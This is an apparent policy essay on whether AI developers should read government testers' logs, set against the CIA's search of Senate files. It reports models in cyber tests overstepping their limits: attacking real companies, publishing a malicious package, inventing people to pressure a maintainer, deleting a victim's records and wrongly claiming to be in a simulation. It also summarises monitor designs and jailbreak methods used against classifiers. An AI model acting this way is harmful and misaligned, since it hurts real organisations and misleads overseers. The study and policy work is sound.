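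In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

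The episode shows how little protection a log provides when nobody reads it. It does not show that a developer needs to watch an independent overseer, because Anthropic was reading records of its own tests, run in a partner's environment with no government tester involved.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three by the next day. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. So the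 company had evidence of a break-in for about three months before anyone looked at it, much as the CIA had held records of the copied summaries for three years.

In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) reported that even its July review had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had agreed to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

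The January incident is the best evidence for keeping logs for a long time. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would have had no record of the attack by August and could not have told the victims. Keeping them also let the company correct its July account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in July.

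Few institutions could search their logs this thoroughly, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out. The article added that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A developer that collects logs and never reads them would therefore have less to report than one that searches them carefully. This is an argument for requiring somebody to read the logs, at least in tests where a model is trying to break into systems.

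The tests lacked more than monitoring. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered a similar case at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also linked Irregular to an incident involving Meta. If the source is right, clearer discussion before the tests would have prevented the break-ins, regardless of who monitored the logs.

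### An incident in a government test

On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed an incident of its own, which is closer to the situation of a developer and its overseer. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking attempts.

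In 10 of the runs, a model went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm.

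The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on the morning of the 28th, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, staff began reviewing what the model had done, and they stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledged that its general security monitoring had detected the activity only after it happened, and that a monitor built to watch the test itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

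AISI had its own transcripts, so it could reconstruct what had happened without a developer's logs. It then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests, containing nearly four million messages, for signs of similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI credited its own security team with the discovery and did not mention a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic has said it plans to assess the transcripts too, but this does not show whether it had its own copies.

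A developer could argue from this that it should watch government tests as well, since two monitors are likely to catch more than one. If the model ran on the developer's servers, a program there might have detected the invented identities on the first day. The developer also has a large interest in the outcome, because Anthropic's model deceived the maintainer and the headlines named Anthropic.

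However, AISI could run the same kind of program over the same text, and it can see things the developer cannot. The alert came from traffic leaving AISI's network, which would not have passed through Anthropic's servers. AISI also knows what the test permits. A model that attacks a simulated company is doing what the tester asked, but its commands may look much the same when it attacks a real one. To tell the two apart, the developer's monitor would need a description of the targets and the rules, so the tester would have to reveal much of the test's design in advance.

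### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

In its response of 31 August, Anthropic gave the testers the job of real-time monitoring. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It did not name UK AISI, but that description seems to cover government testers.

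Under these rules, tests run by default in a sealed environment that can connect only to the model's API. Testers check that the environment is sealed before each test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot complete a task often looks for a way around it. In the prompt, they must state which targets and actions are allowed and phrase the limits as instructions, for example by telling the model not to use the internet rather than claiming that there is no internet. During the test, the evaluator's own monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

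Anthropic built something similar for its internal tests, a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out. It did not demand the right to run that classifier on every outside test, which suggests it thought a competent tester could do the monitoring. However, for tests that need internet access, Anthropic said it would work with the evaluator to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds. It did not say whose monitor would be used, and a developer could use such discussions to ask for a much closer view of the test.

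Some evidence suggests that live monitoring would have worked. When Anthropic replayed the incidents for its September assessment, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The ordinary cyber classifiers on a released model, Fable 5, would have blocked the first three incidents. But a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's repeated claims that everything around it was simulated as true. These results come from Anthropic alone, and it built the live monitors after it knew what had gone wrong, so the results probably overstate how well the same tools would handle incidents it had not anticipated.

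### Repairing safeguards and tests

A developer that learns how testers got past its safeguards can fix them before criminals find the same method. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of such work. The two government bodies attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect attempts to misuse its models. They tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

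Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the classifiers, along with versions of the models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and its internal rules on which requests to refuse. Testers could see the scores the classifiers produced, which helped them refine their attacks.

The testers found they could get past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into innocent-looking fragments, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering in response. Finally, they developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to give many kinds of forbidden answer, by encoding whole exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic decided that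 patching this one attack would not be enough and redesigned the safeguards. It gave no figures for how well any of these fixes worked.

A developer might learn more from the logs than from the testers' reports. A report usually concentrates on the attack that succeeded, while the log also contains the attempts that almost did. The government testers had built a system that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak, and each intermediate version could be a useful example for training a better classifier. Also, in tests of safeguards, unlike other tests, the developer's program has to read every message because it is what is being tested, so a tester could not sensibly ask for the messages to be hidden from it.

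Developers may also be able to spot a faulty test. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. An engineer at the developer who read the transcript might have noticed and told AISI. But Anthropic had the transcripts from Irregular's environment for months without noticing that the environment was connected to the internet. A developer whose model has just scored badly also has a motive to find fault with the test, so the tester would have to check every complaint.

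The main reply to the argument from repair is that testers can tell the developer what it needs to know, and can choose when. Anthropic's account supports this. The company credited the government testers with finding the weaknesses it listed, and did not attribute any of the repairs to its reading of their logs. It also described daily contact with the testers during critical periods, when they could have passed on urgent findings. A tester that controls disclosure can report one attack, wait for the repair, and then try a related attack the developer has not seen. The second attack helps show whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only the example it received.

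This reply is weaker when a tester is slow. A tester that holds back a serious flaw in a product already used by millions puts those people at risk. Testers may also be unable to understand what they have found. To study the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic re-ran the model from chosen points in the transcript, changed the evidence it was given, and examined its internal activity. An outside tester would often have no access to the model's internals, and Anthropic could not have done this work from a one-page summary. But the tester can hand over the full transcript of the run that went wrong and keep the rest, and a deadline for reporting serious flaws would prevent most of the delay.

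A tester's freedom to choose also depends on its bargaining position. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described UK AISI's loss of access in late September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A tester in that position may find it hard to refuse a developer who asks to see more of its work.

### How far each argument goes

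An institution's duty to protect secrets justifies logging who connected to its system and what they opened, and keeping the log while a breach might still come to light. It justifies reading only the entries that bear on a particular suspicion. People with authority to investigate should read them, and someone on the overseer's side should know about it. The institution may use what it finds to close the breach and, if the evidence is sound, to report a crime. The CIA's search for its own documents might have met these conditions if the agency had spoken to the committee first. Its search of the staff's emails could not have met them, nor could an accusation to prosecutors that had no factual basis.

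Safety justifies more reading than this, because a dangerous test needs a monitor while it is running, even if no one suspects a problem. Safety also justifies keeping transcripts for many months. When a developer runs the test, it should monitor the test and keep the transcripts itself. When a government body runs the test on its own machines, it can collect, keep and read the record, and the developer has a strong claim to step in only if the government body has no adequate monitor. Either may use the record to stop a run, warn victims and correct the model's behaviour. In UK AISI's case, these purposes would entitle the developers to learn a great deal about the 10 runs in which a model misbehaved, but would give them no reason to study the other 112.

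Of the three arguments, only the repair argument is mainly about using the tester's information. It supports using whatever the tester reports, including to train better safeguards. It does little to justify keeping everything the tester typed, since even a classifier under attack can process each message without storing it. The near misses in a log would have some value to the developer, but the tester can decide whether to share those too, once it no longer needs them for a retest.

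## The case for letting overseers work unobserved

An institution may have good reasons to watch its overseer, but most of the harm falls on the overseer. Senator Feinstein argued in 2014 that the CIA's search of the committee's drive might have been illegal. Two inspectors general have since warned that government monitoring could discourage congressional staff from investigating and whistleblowers from coming forward. AI testers also worry that a developer who sees the test can spoil it.

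### Feinstein's legal claims

In her Senate speech of 11 March, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, Feinstein (2014) said the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers (including the Speech or Debate Clause), the Fourth Amendment, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Executive Order 12333. She said she had limited information because the CIA had not answered her questions.

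Her broadest claim was about the separation of powers, the division of authority among Congress, the executive and the courts. Congress can hardly supervise an agency that searches congressional investigators' files whenever it suspects them of something. The Speech or Debate Clause makes part of that principle a specific rule by barring anyone from questioning members of Congress "in any other place" about their speeches and debates. The clause also protects other legislative acts and sometimes covers staff.

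In a 2014 memorandum, *Who's Overseeing Whom*, the Congressional Research Service compared the CIA's search with two court cases. In *United States v. Rayburn House Office Building*, FBI agents with a warrant searched a congressman's office for evidence of bribery. The federal appeals court in Washington held that they violated the Speech or Debate Clause because they could read legislative papers before he had a chance to claim privilege. The court thought such disclosure could discourage legislators from exchanging views even if prosecutors never used the papers. The CIA also gave the committee no chance to claim privilege, and it had no warrant.

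But the appeals court for the western states disagreed with that reading in *United States v. Renzi*, holding that the clause keeps papers from investigators only when they are investigating a legislative act, which taking a bribe is not. On that view, the clause would protect the committee if the CIA's purpose is described as investigating the Senate's inquiry, but perhaps not if it is described as investigating a breach of the rules on classified information. The Congressional Research Service added that the privilege seemed to matter only in a later legal proceeding, and the Justice Department never brought one.

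The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, writing in Lawfare, a website on national security law, doubted that the CIA had broken it. It was unclear who controlled access to computers that the CIA had supplied for the committee's use, and courts disagreed about whether breaking a rule on how to use a computer counts as unauthorised access. *The CIA Can't Hack Senate Computers Because They Own Them, Experts Say* (Sternstein, 2014) reports a similar view from former federal attorneys and scholars.

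Another commentary in Lawfare pointed out that the act also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. Taterka (2016) replied in *Prosecuting the CIA* that the exemption cannot cover a search that violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. Officials with a special need may sometimes search without suspecting a particular person, but Taterka thought the CIA had gone beyond this exception. Taterka still found it unclear whether the CIA had acted "without authorization", which prosecutors would have had to prove.

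The staff had clicked through a warning that they had no expectation of privacy, which weakens the Fourth Amendment claim. The promises of 2009 support the claim, as does a court filing in which the CIA itself described the work product on the computers as "the property of the Committee", according to a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2014). Feinstein read Executive Order 12333 as forbidding the CIA to conduct searches or surveillance inside the United States. The order is a presidential instruction to the intelligence agencies, so the executive branch is mainly responsible for enforcing it.

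No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims in the CIA's case. Prosecutors considered only possible crimes, and Spokane Public Radio reported in *No Criminal Charges in Senate CIA Spat, Justice Department Says* (2014) that they found too little evidence in July 2014 to open an investigation. Their decision left the constitutional question open, since a search can violate the separation of powers without being a crime. VICE News reported in *The CIA Just Admitted That It Spied on the US Senate* that Senator Mark Udall called the search unconstitutional after a briefing on the inspector general's findings. The inspector general, however, had based those findings on the 2009 understanding. After the Justice Department's decision, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden was still asking whether CIA officials believed they had the authority to conduct such a search again.

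*Rayburn* seems to deserve the most weight, because under that ruling, reading legislative papers is a harm in itself. But the Supreme Court has never adopted that interpretation, and a court could apply it only if a suitable case came before it.

### What an AI tester could use

Very few of these legal protections would help a government tester against a developer. The separation of powers protects one branch of government from another, and the Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators and some of their staff. Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence agencies. The Fourth Amendment restrains the state, so it might protect a developer from a government inspector, but it would not stop the developer from reading its own server logs. The CFAA applies to companies and would matter if a developer broke into a tester's machines, but a developer hardly needs permission to look at its own machines.

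AI developers also have a different kind of leverage over their overseers. The CIA could ask prosecutors to consider charging the committee's staff, while a developer's main threat against a government tester is to withhold its next model, which is usually legal. A tester that wants privacy therefore has to negotiate for it or persuade a legislature to require it.

An AI developer and its tester could still adopt the procedure that the *Rayburn* court wanted, even though the tester is not a legislature. Their contract might let the tester mark sensitive material before anyone at the developer reads a log, with an exception for emergencies.

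### Whether monitoring makes people ask less

An investigator who expects the agency to see every search may avoid the most revealing ones. The best official discussion of this risk is in *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024), a report by the department's Office of the Inspector General on how prosecutors looked for the sources of leaks to the press.

Prosecutors made most of their demands for congressional records between September 2017 and March 2018. They sought records from telephone, email and other companies on two members of Congress and 43 people who had been congressional staffers when newspapers published the secrets in question. They almost always asked for metadata rather than the contents of messages. They had picked most of the staffers because, shortly before a newspaper published a secret, an agency or a colleague had given them access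 to it or they had otherwise come across it at work. These staffers became suspects because of what they had read while doing their jobs, and a log of an overseer's searches could be used to pick suspects in the same way.

The inspector general concluded that demanding records on so little evidence "risks chilling Congress's ability to conduct oversight", and noted that even metadata can reveal a staffer's contact with a whistleblower, a donor or a campaign group. The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had a political motive. Twenty-one of the staffers worked for Democrats, 20 for Republicans and two in nonpartisan jobs.

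This was a judgement about a risk, not a measurement of how anyone behaved. Most of those affected did not know about the demands at the time, so they could not have changed their behaviour in response. Prosecutors had obtained 40 court orders forbidding companies to tell their customers about the demands, and they renewed about 30 of them, some for up to four years. Any effect probably began in June 2021, when the press revealed the demands. Researchers could look for it by checking whether staff then turned down briefings or asked for fewer documents.

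Whistleblowers have more to lose than congressional staff because they often work for the agency they are complaining about. On 19 March 2014, eight days after Feinstein's speech, CIA security officers told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for all the intelligence agencies, that they had obtained emails between his head of whistleblower protection and congressional staff, in an inquiry that grew out of routine monitoring of government computers. McCullough notified the leaders of the intelligence committees that month, but the public did not see his two notices until 2018, according to *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018).

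In a passage quoted by Just Security, McCullough called the monitoring "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence, but he worried about a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. He said in a statement quoted in an opinion piece in The Hill that most of the emails concerned current or developing complaints, and that CIA security had put excerpts in a report. Taylor and Landay reported in *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* that one confidential email concerned alleged retaliation against a whistleblower in connection with the torture report. The CIA thus obtained correspondence about its dispute with the committee while that dispute was still going on.

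McCullough, too, was expressing a fear. He and the Justice Department's inspector general knew the people and institutions involved, so their concern deserves some weight, but neither showed that anyone had asked fewer questions or kept quiet. A fall in complaints after Taylor and Landay's story appeared in 2014 would be better evidence, though still hard to interpret, because whistleblowers had other reasons to be nervous that year.

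The torture investigation is some evidence against a strong chilling effect. Some committee staff probably knew that the CIA kept records of their activity, yet the team produced a 6,300-page study severely criticizing the agency. They may have worked so freely only because they thought their drive was private, and nobody can count the searches they decided not to run. Still, as far as we can see, they concealed a discovery, the Panetta Review, but kept looking. The CIA's request to prosecutors came too late to affect that research, although the next investigators to work on an agency's computers will know about it.

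A developer has much less power over an individual tester, who does not work for it and is unlikely to face prosecution at its request. But a government tester might still leave out a question to protect sensitive information. The AI Security Institute has explained that working out in detail how AI could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific methods. A tester that knows which step in making a weapon defeats most amateurs might not want to put a question about that step on a company's server, where an employee or a hacker could find it. The test would then omit something that a government is unusually well placed to ask. There is no public evidence that a tester has done this, but concern about secrecy seems more likely to deter testers than personal fear.

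### Keeping the test from the developer

A simpler reason for privacy is the integrity of the tests, which measure less if the developer can prepare the model for them. UK AISI made this argument in an early post, from before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It wanted evaluators to be able to protect their tests, "for example, through non-logging guarantees", which are developers' promises not to record testers' queries.

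The post is evidence of what the institute wanted in its early days, not of its current policy or any promise it obtained. It also left open what "non-logging" would cover, for example whether a developer could keep a security log that nobody read. A later EU code of practice for developers addresses the storage of testers' queries.

The institute's working methods help explain the request. Because it finished its tests before a model arrived, it could not easily replace a test that leaked. It also kept the tasks it used to find the best prompts separate from those for scoring, because using the same tasks for both can make a model look more capable than it is. If a developer trained a model on logged questions, the scores could overstate its ability in much the same way.

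A log that nobody uses doesn't harm the test, but an employee could open it years later, perhaps after the managers who promised not to use it have left. Deleting the log prevents this, though the tester may find it as hard to confirm that the log was deleted as to confirm that nobody used it.

In the same post, the institute also asked for a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access to fine-tuning, so that it could find out what a model could do at its worst. This makes its other request harder to grant, because it was asking developers to provide their most dangerous models and keep the fewest records of how testers used them. The institute responded by describing its own precautions, which included regular attempts to break into its own systems, access only for staff who needed it, and code names for companies and tests. These would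 reduce the risk of a leak, but a developer would have to take much of that on trust.

### Lawyers' test prompts

American courts already protect some people who need to question an opponent's AI model without revealing their strategy. Under the work-product doctrine, a party to a lawsuit usually cannot obtain papers the other side's lawyers prepared for the case. The protection is strongest for opinion work product, which reveals what the lawyers were thinking, and weaker for fact work product, which an opponent can sometimes obtain by showing a real need for it.

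In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors accused the company of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. They supported the claim with prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books, along with its replies. OpenAI then demanded all the prompts and replies from their testing, including those that did not support their claims, as Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* explains.

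A magistrate judge ordered the authors suing OpenAI to hand over their unused tests of ChatGPT. They had argued that OpenAI could run its own tests, but he thought it could not reproduce theirs without the exact prompts and account settings, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025). On 8 August 2024 the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, overruled him. She held that the authors' lawyers had written the prompts, which contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". She therefore considered the unused tests opinion work product, which Bloomberg Law quotes her as calling "virtually undiscoverable", and found that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them.

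The authors won only partial secrecy. They had given up protection for the prompts they relied on in their complaint, but not for the rest, as McGuireWoods (2024) notes. In a later case against Anthropic, a court in the same federal district cited *Tremblay* and rejected a similar demand for every unused prompt and reply. According to Mondaq, that court said the demand went too far whichever kind of work product was involved.

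These decisions come from trial courts, and Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look the Discoverability of Artificial Intelligence Prompts* (2026) counted only a handful. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* finds that the outcome often depends on whether a lawyer or a client used the AI tool, and how closely a lawyer directed the work. A government chemist testing a model before release is not normally preparing for a lawsuit, so the doctrine would probably not apply.

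*Tremblay* also concerned what the authors had to hand over in court. The lawyers had typed their prompts into OpenAI's product, but the court did not decide what OpenAI could read in records on its own servers, which is the more important question for a government tester.

The judge recognised that a list of prompts can reveal how somebody thinks, including the lines of attack that failed, and that reasoning is still useful. A developer with that list would learn what the tester suspected as well as what it could prove. The magistrate judge also had a point, because a developer accused of releasing a dangerous model cannot properly answer the accusation without knowing what the tester asked.

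The district judge's compromise would suit AI testing fairly well. A tester would give the developer the prompts and settings behind any result it relies on, and could keep the rest private. But the compromise seems to need one change. A lawyer represents one side and may keep quiet about tests that hurt the client's case, but a government tester should report how many attempts failed as well as the one that worked, which it can do without disclosing the text of every attempt.

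### Who checks the overseer

The main objection to letting overseers work unobserved is that they misbehave and make mistakes too. James Wolfe, the committee's director of security, was responsible for protecting its secrets during one of the leak investigations. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement about his repeated contacts with reporters to FBI agents who were looking for a leak, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General records in a footnote.

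Committee staff had also bypassed a safeguard during the torture investigation. Under the 2009 letters, CIA reviewers were to check documents before they left the agency's building. Feinstein acknowledged that staff had removed part of the Panetta Review without this check, after blacking out sensitive names and locations themselves. She argued that this was lawful and necessary because the CIA had previously destroyed interrogation videotapes and withdrawn documents. Even if she was right, staff had decided for themselves when a security agreement no longer bound them. AI testers can cause more direct harm, as UK AISI found in July 2026 when models in its tests acted against real people and organisations.

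A rule that nobody may ever examine an overseer's activity would be hard to defend, but the overseen institution does not have to do the examining. FBI agents questioned Wolfe, which did not require giving the CIA access to the committee's files. UK AISI's own security staff discovered its incident. An outside body can also investigate an overseer without gaining an advantage in the overseer's next inspection.

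Outside investigators also need limits, as the Justice Department's demands for congressional records showed. At the time, the department had stricter rules for obtaining journalists' records than for Congress's. Prosecutors had to try other sources before approaching the press, which arguably encouraged them to start with congressional staff, whose records they sought about three years before those of journalists. Under changes made in 2023 and 2024, prosecutors seeking congressional records from a third party needed approval from the department's Public Integrity Section and had to alert the department's leaders. If they wanted a court order delaying notice to Congress, they also had to tell the judge whose records were involved.

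A similar procedure could work for AI testing. A developer that suspected the tester itself of a leak would take its evidence to an outsider both sides had agreed on, who could approve a search of particular entries and keep the rest closed. If somebody seemed to be using the account to cause harm at that moment, the developer could suspend it before going to the outsider.

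## What a developer can learn from a government tester's logs

A developer could learn much more than the questions from a complete log of a government test, though much less from metadata alone. No public evidence shows a developer studying a government tester's log this way. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote for Google DeepMind that contracts and zero-logging protocols have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Where a zero-logging protocol works, the developer has no stored text but may still have metadata.

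### The questions

The test questions are the easiest thing to obtain from the logs. If the logs store the full text, they contain the exact wording of each question, the instructions around it and the model's replies. They may not include the correct answers, but a large developer employs or can hire experts who could supply most of them. Metadata alone would show roughly how many questions there were and how long they were, but not their subjects.

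Some benchmark builders consider their questions no longer secret after a single run on a company's server. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a test made up of puzzles. The test's creators kept their fully private questions off OpenAI's servers.

A stored question stays useful as long as the tester keeps asking it, which could be years. UK AISI compares new models with older ones by giving them the same tests, so it loses part of that comparison whenever it retires a question. Leaking some questions about weapons or hacking would also be dangerous long after the tester stopped using them.

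### The threats behind the questions

The AI Security Institute designs its tests around "pathways to harm", the steps someone could take to cause damage with a model. It wants the questions to cover all the ways a model could help with those steps, and the prompts to imitate the kind of person it is worried about. If that person is a beginner, the prompts might come directly from recorded conversations between beginners and AI models.

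Somebody who read all the questions could therefore try to infer the tester's judgements. If 40 questions concerned one step in making a weapon and only two concerned each of the others, the tester might consider that step the main obstacle. Clumsy phrasing would suggest that the tester had amateurs in mind. Some of those judgements may rest on intelligence that the developer's staff are not cleared to read.

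The inference could easily be wrong. A tester may ask more about one step because the answers are easier to grade. The institute also uses proxies, safer tasks that stand in for ones too dangerous to test directly, so a question's subject may not closely match the actual threat. A developer would struggle to tell which questions came from secret reports and which from a university course. A foreign intelligence service that stole the log might do better, because it could compare the questions with secrets it already held.

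A developer can learn all this only by reading the logged text, unless the tester's account or project names reveal it. The knowledge will probably remain current after the test, since governments are likely to revise their view of what makes a weapon hard to build more slowly than companies release models.

### The techniques for drawing out a capability

Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. To do this, the AI Security Institute rewrites prompts, breaks through safeguards and adjusts settings such as temperature, which affects how much a model's replies vary. It also builds scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and queries it repeatedly.

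A log of this work would show both failed and successful attempts. A developer could probably tell the institute's practice tasks from the ones it scores, because the institute would keep changing the wording of the same task in practice runs but use the same instructions for many different tasks in the scored test. The developer would need the prompts to see most of this, but a setting such as temperature is usually sent in a separate field, so the developer might still have it after deleting the text.

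A tester can also expose its technique while keeping its questions secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic could read the code UK AISI used to feed questions into a model, but not the questions. Neither side risked any secrets, because the model and the biology questions were already public.

A tester's techniques probably become outdated faster than its questions. Phrasing that gets the best performance from one model may help little with its successor, and an attack on a safeguard loses much of its value once the developer has fixed the safeguard. Scaffolding may stay useful longer, because a tester can adapt it to new models.

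Developers can also use this knowledge to improve a test. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it could have helped ARC, the evaluator now called METR, find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. Bucknall and colleagues, who quote this, accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they argue that a developer could give much of the same help, and leave the tester more independent, by telling the tester more about the model.

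### The order of work

The AI Security Institute has published an outline of how it decides whether to test a model further. It starts with automated tests that take a few days and cover many subjects. If these produce a worrying or surprising result, it spends another week or two on manual work, which can include experts questioning the model. A large jump in capability can lead to several more weeks of testing, sometimes including studies of how much the model helps people with a task. The institute called this process a pilot and an ideal it was still working towards.

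A developer that knew the outline of the tests could infer a result from what the tester did next. Suppose automated tests in five subjects finished on Tuesday, and by Thursday people were typing questions by hand. The developer might conclude, before it received a report, that something had worried the tester. It could detect the switch from the request times alone, because a program can send requests steadily through the night while a person pauses to read each reply. To learn which subject had caused the worry, it would need the text of the requests, or each of the tester's teams would have to use a separate account.

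A tester's stopping point is harder to interpret. If the requests end on a Friday, the tester may have found what it wanted or run out of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, far more than testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot re-run failed tests. So a developer could be wrong to assume that a tester who finished early was satisfied.

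Knowing the order of the tester's work loses most of its value to the developer once the tester reports, usually within weeks. But the developer may be deciding during those weeks whether to release the model.

### Staff, skill and schedule

The best public evidence of what a developer can infer from metadata comes from an investigation of commercial rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's replies. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved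 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns more than 16 million exchanges, far more than a typical government test is likely to produce. A government tester also has less reason to hide, and the developer may already have met its staff. But if a tester did use an anonymous account, the developer might still recognize the tester. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts and a concentration on a few subjects, and a government test is likely to have both.

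If the developer already knew who the tester was, the log would mainly add detail about how the team works. The number of access keys and the hours of activity would suggest how many people were involved, and a day without requests might mean that their software had broken. If the log included the text of the prompts, an engineer could also judge the team's skill, for example from how quickly they noticed a faulty prompt. The developer could use this information to negotiate the next test, because it would know roughly how much the team could finish in a week. An estimate of the team's skill might remain accurate for a year or more, until enough people had left or improved, while knowledge of the current schedule is useful only until the test ends.

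### An invented test with 6,000 records

Suppose a government tester has 200 chemistry questions. It writes each question in 3 wordings, in case the model's answer depends on the phrasing, and asks each wording 10 times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate, since a model that is right half the time on average will get fewer than three or more than seven right in about 11% of such tests. A single attempt would be much less reliable. The developer's server records 200 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 requests.

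If the developer kept the text, a program could group identical prompts. Each prompt would appear 10 times, which leaves 6,000 ÷ 10 = 600 different prompts. The program could then group those with similar wording, three to a group, which leaves 600 ÷ 3 = 200 questions.

Grouping prompts by similarity is less exact than finding identical text, because two questions that differ only in the name of a chemical may look more alike than two wordings of the same question. But if nearly every group contained three prompts, a group of six would probably contain two questions. A large developer could easily group prompts this way. Anthropic says it has recognised variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts.

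The developer would now have a list of questions short enough for one chemist to read, with 30 replies to each. The chemist could mark the replies and might find, for example, that the model answered one question correctly in 27 of 30 replies and another in none. The developer could then estimate the tester's results without seeing the tester's marks.

If the developer deleted the text and kept only the time of each request and the lengths of the prompt and reply, it could still infer that the tester had sent 600 prompts 10 times each. The 10 copies of a prompt would all have the same length. Some different prompts would share a length by chance, so if the lengths were scattered evenly over 1,000 possible values, the 600 prompts would have only about 450 different lengths. But the number of requests with each prompt length would still be a multiple of 10, so the developer could divide the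 total number of requests by 10 to get the number of prompts.

Grouping the 600 prompts into 200 questions would be much harder, because rewording a question usually changes its length. The developer might manage it if the tester's program sent the three wordings of each question together and paused before the next question. Reply lengths would also give some clues. Ten one-line replies might be refusals, though they could also be short correct answers.

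If the developer had kept the text of an earlier run, it could match the lengths of those questions with the lengths in a later run and recognise that the tester was reusing them. Deleting the text of later runs would then protect the tester less than it seems to. The developer still could not work out the subject of an unfamiliar question from its length. NCC Group (2025), a security company, warned of a related problem in its review of a Google system, where attacks based on timing could unmask users. Google acknowledged the risk but called it theoretical.

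A tester with deeper access to the model might leave fewer records. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a tester who can see the probability of each possible next word doesn't need to repeat a question as often. For multiple-choice questions, 600 requests might be enough where a tester without those probabilities would need 6,000.

### What the logs leave out

A developer can grade the model's replies itself, but it may not use the same rules as the tester. The AI Security Institute, for example, can give partial credit for incomplete solutions. If the institute grades the replies on its own machines, its rules won't appear in the developer's log. The developer could still guess the rules for a multiple-choice question, or for a hacking exercise in which the model either retrieves the hidden text or fails.

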